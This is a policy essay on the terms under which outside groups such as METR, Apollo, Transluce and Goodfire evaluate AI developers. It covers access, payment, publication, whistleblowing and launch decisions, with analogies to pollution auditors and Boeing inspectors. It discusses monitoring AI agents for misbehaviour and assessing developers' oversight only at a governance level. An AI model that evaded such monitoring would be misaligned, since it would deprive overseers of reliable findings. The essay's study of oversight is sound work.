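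METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. The two also have a preliminary agreement that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring once they settle the scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Thezvi thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight. If The Information is right that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, Goodfire has at least shown that it can refuse OpenAI.

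The table applies the six questions to the three arrangements.

| | METR's inquiry at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Pays | METR, with free model access from OpenAI | Not Anthropic, under its own criteria | METR refuses payment as a policy; unclear for the others |
| May be examined | Agents' behaviour between set dates | Most internal systems, but not model architecture | Agreed models, records and questions |
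| Controls publication | METR, but OpenAI could redact anything non-public | METR, with narrow redactions it can dispute | Varies; Apollo's findings are protected, but not all its evidence |
| Receives serious findings | OpenAI, then the public | Anthropic, then the public | OpenAI, then the public in part |
| Can end it | OpenAI, by not extending the visits | Apparently Anthropic, despite its promise of ongoing access | Fixed terms for Apollo and Transluce; OpenAI decides on renewal |

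### Sam Altman's pledge

In September, after Amodei had promised to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Thezvi adds that none of the assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main reason Amodei gave for embedding evaluators.

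OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving the evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Altman's promise was vague because employees have different levels of access. At a company that guards its designs closely, many of them probably cannot see those designs. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also suggest that the company grant further requests unless it can give a specific reason to refuse. OpenAI's agreements do not meet that standard either, since its own risk assessors can presumably read Slack and question a colleague without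 asking permission.

OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, and a company can reasonably start small. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September. Thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. OpenAI has given a rough date for a second assessment by Transluce, but no date for employee-like access.

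### Why outsiders need employees

An outside evaluator given thousands of documents may not know which ones matter. If a manager has left an internal evaluator's finding out of the launch report, an outsider who reads the report will see nothing wrong with it. She will discover the omission only if she finds the original test results or the internal evaluator tells her.

Employees also know things that nobody has written down. But Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may move sensitive conversations to places that external evaluators cannot see.

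OpenAI's terms with Apollo give employees more reason to be careful. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. She therefore cannot say much without OpenAI knowing that she came forward, and she may remember that it recently dismissed three colleagues in a dispute over their dealings with outsiders.

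Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with approved employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule has a sensible purpose, since employees misremember things and repeat rumours. It should work tolerably well for technical claims that Apollo can check against the company's records, but it is much less suitable for detecting suppression. If a manager tells an evaluator in a corridor to leave out a result, the evaluator's word may be the only evidence. Apollo could then reveal that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but apparently not what it was.

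METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. An evaluator could routinely interview everyone on a team, so that agreeing to talk would not mark anyone as a critic.

### Where a serious finding should go

An outside evaluator who finds a serious weakness needs someone else to tell if the company does nothing about it. METR's public report on its March trial at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for this. Anthropic fixed one serious bug less than 24 hours after METR found it, so no such procedure was needed in that case, but other companies may be slower or may dispute the finding.

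Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first report to a named senior employee who is formally accountable for the response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. In exceptional cases, they would send a largely unredacted report to a government agency. The paper recommends that companies adopt the internal steps now. It leaves reports to government for later, because developers might not volunteer for an assessment that could lead to one.

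The paper does not settle which findings are serious enough for the board. This gap matters because the evaluator and the company are most likely to disagree when a finding would be expensive to act on. Letting the evaluator decide would be simplest, since an unnecessary letter wastes only a little of the directors' time.

Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to be able to report serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or from their own organisation. An organisation that needs a developer's permission to do its work has a reason to keep a troublesome employee quiet, much as a product manager has a reason to sideline an internal critic. The researchers want assessment agreements to preserve existing whistleblowing rights and make exceptions to confidentiality. They concede that defining what an evaluator may report may be hard,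 and that such protections could expose developers to more liability.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's honesty can depend on who hires her. Many factories there were required to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 factories. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

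Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks suggested that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

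Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than deciding whether a model is deceptive. Competent evaluators may disagree about a model, so a different answer on a recheck would not prove that the first evaluator was dishonest. Random assignment needs interchangeable auditors, and Goodfire could not easily do Apollo's job. Gujarat's regulator could also punish or close a factory, which is presumably why honest reports led to less pollution.

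The basic conflict is still similar, because an auditor who relies on a company for her next job may report what it wants to hear. METR's footnote describes a mild version of this pressure. To reduce it, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public agency could assign evaluators from an approved list and have a second group recheck a sample of their work.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

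In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's own employees check parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than most outsiders could, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them, but Boeing pays their salaries.

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the House of Representatives investigated how the FAA had approved the aircraft. Its final report (2020) cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated certification work. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software later involved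 in both crashes activated by mistake, a result he considered catastrophic. Several of the delegated employees knew about this but did not tell the FAA.

The survey shows that a formal duty to the public may not be enough to protect someone whose employer sets her pay, though it does not prove that pressure caused that silence or the crashes. Boeing later reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but in 2024 an FAA-appointed expert panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

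The comparison applies best to an AI company's internal evaluators, who have the same conflict of interest and usually no regulator to report to. It applies less well to METR's staff, whose salaries the developer does not pay, but after months in the same offices they may come to share the developer's assumptions or hope to work for it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, asking colleagues outside the company to review their findings, and requiring evaluators to wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor.

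Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf could hold up a new airliner by refusing to approve something, because it cannot carry passengers without the FAA's approval. METR's staff are freer to criticise a model, but the developer can release it without their approval.

### Voluntary access and legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let outside evaluators in. A developer that decides when to commission a review may do so mainly when it expects a good result. It could also stop inviting evaluators in a year when the findings would be embarrassing.

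The White House Accord does little to change this. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it risks bad publicity and perhaps the president's disapproval.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, as Charnock and colleagues note. A covered developer cannot skip the audit in a year when it would be inconvenient. However, the word "retain" suggests that the developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The auditor's task is also to check compliance, so a developer might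 pass even if its model posed a danger that the requirements did not anticipate.

The voluntary arrangements can be more thorough than the compulsory audit, at least for now. METR can follow an unexpected lead at Anthropic that an auditor working from a list of requirements might never notice. But only a legal duty can ensure that outside evaluation continues if the company changes its mind. Lawmakers could combine the two by requiring developers to admit evaluators chosen by a public body.

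### Secrets, cost and scarce expertise

Developers have good reason to worry about sharing secrets with outside evaluators. An evaluator who has seen how a model works keeps that knowledge if she later joins a competitor. Evaluators' security can also fail. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its computer systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

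A developer's secrets are easier to protect when evaluators work on its premises. During the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, staff accompanied the evaluators, who used computers that never left the building. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that outsiders can inspect AI companies just as they inspect nuclear plants and aircraft, whose makers also have secrets to protect. This seems right, although government inspectors in those industries have legal duties of confidentiality that a nonprofit's staff may not have.

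The legal risks are harder to remove. Charnock and colleagues note that a court may order the disclosure of internal documents once a company has shared them. Companies that already face lawsuits may therefore want to share as little as possible.

Evaluations also take time from engineers who would otherwise be fixing the faults. For the largest developers, this lost time is probably minor compared with the damage from an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. It would matter more to a small company, which is a reason to limit any legal duty to the largest ones.

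The shortage of qualified people is more serious. METR carried out both summer projects at OpenAI with Redwood's help, and it is now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The shortage makes it hard to rotate evaluators or assign them at random, and if METR has a blind spot, both companies may share it. More money would help, but anyone who can find a subtle flaw in an AI company's systems could probably earn far more by working for such a company.

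A narrow evaluation can also reassure people too much. OpenAI will be able to say truthfully that independent experts have examined its safety tests, even though Transluce had only six weeks and could not publish everything. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter that include what the evaluators could not examine, but readers may still remember only that an independent evaluation took place.

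### Can an outside evaluator delay a launch?

The published terms of these arrangements do not let an evaluator delay a launch. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, so readers could not object beforehand. Transluce hopes to study in early 2027 how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions. The study may show whether bad results ever delay a model, but Transluce will not be able to delay one itself.

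Some inspectors do have the power to block a product. An American slaughterhouse cannot process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. But that inspector answers to the government, and the law specifies what to look for. A private group with a veto over AI models would answer only to its board and donors, and it could mistakenly block a useful product. Developers would also be unlikely to invite it to evaluate their models.

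A developer could instead promise not to launch a model until its board has replied in writing to any serious finding from an outside evaluator. This would usually delay the launch by a few days, and the board could still override the finding. If the promise were in the developer's published safety framework, California could fine the developer for breaking it, although the developer could rewrite the framework.
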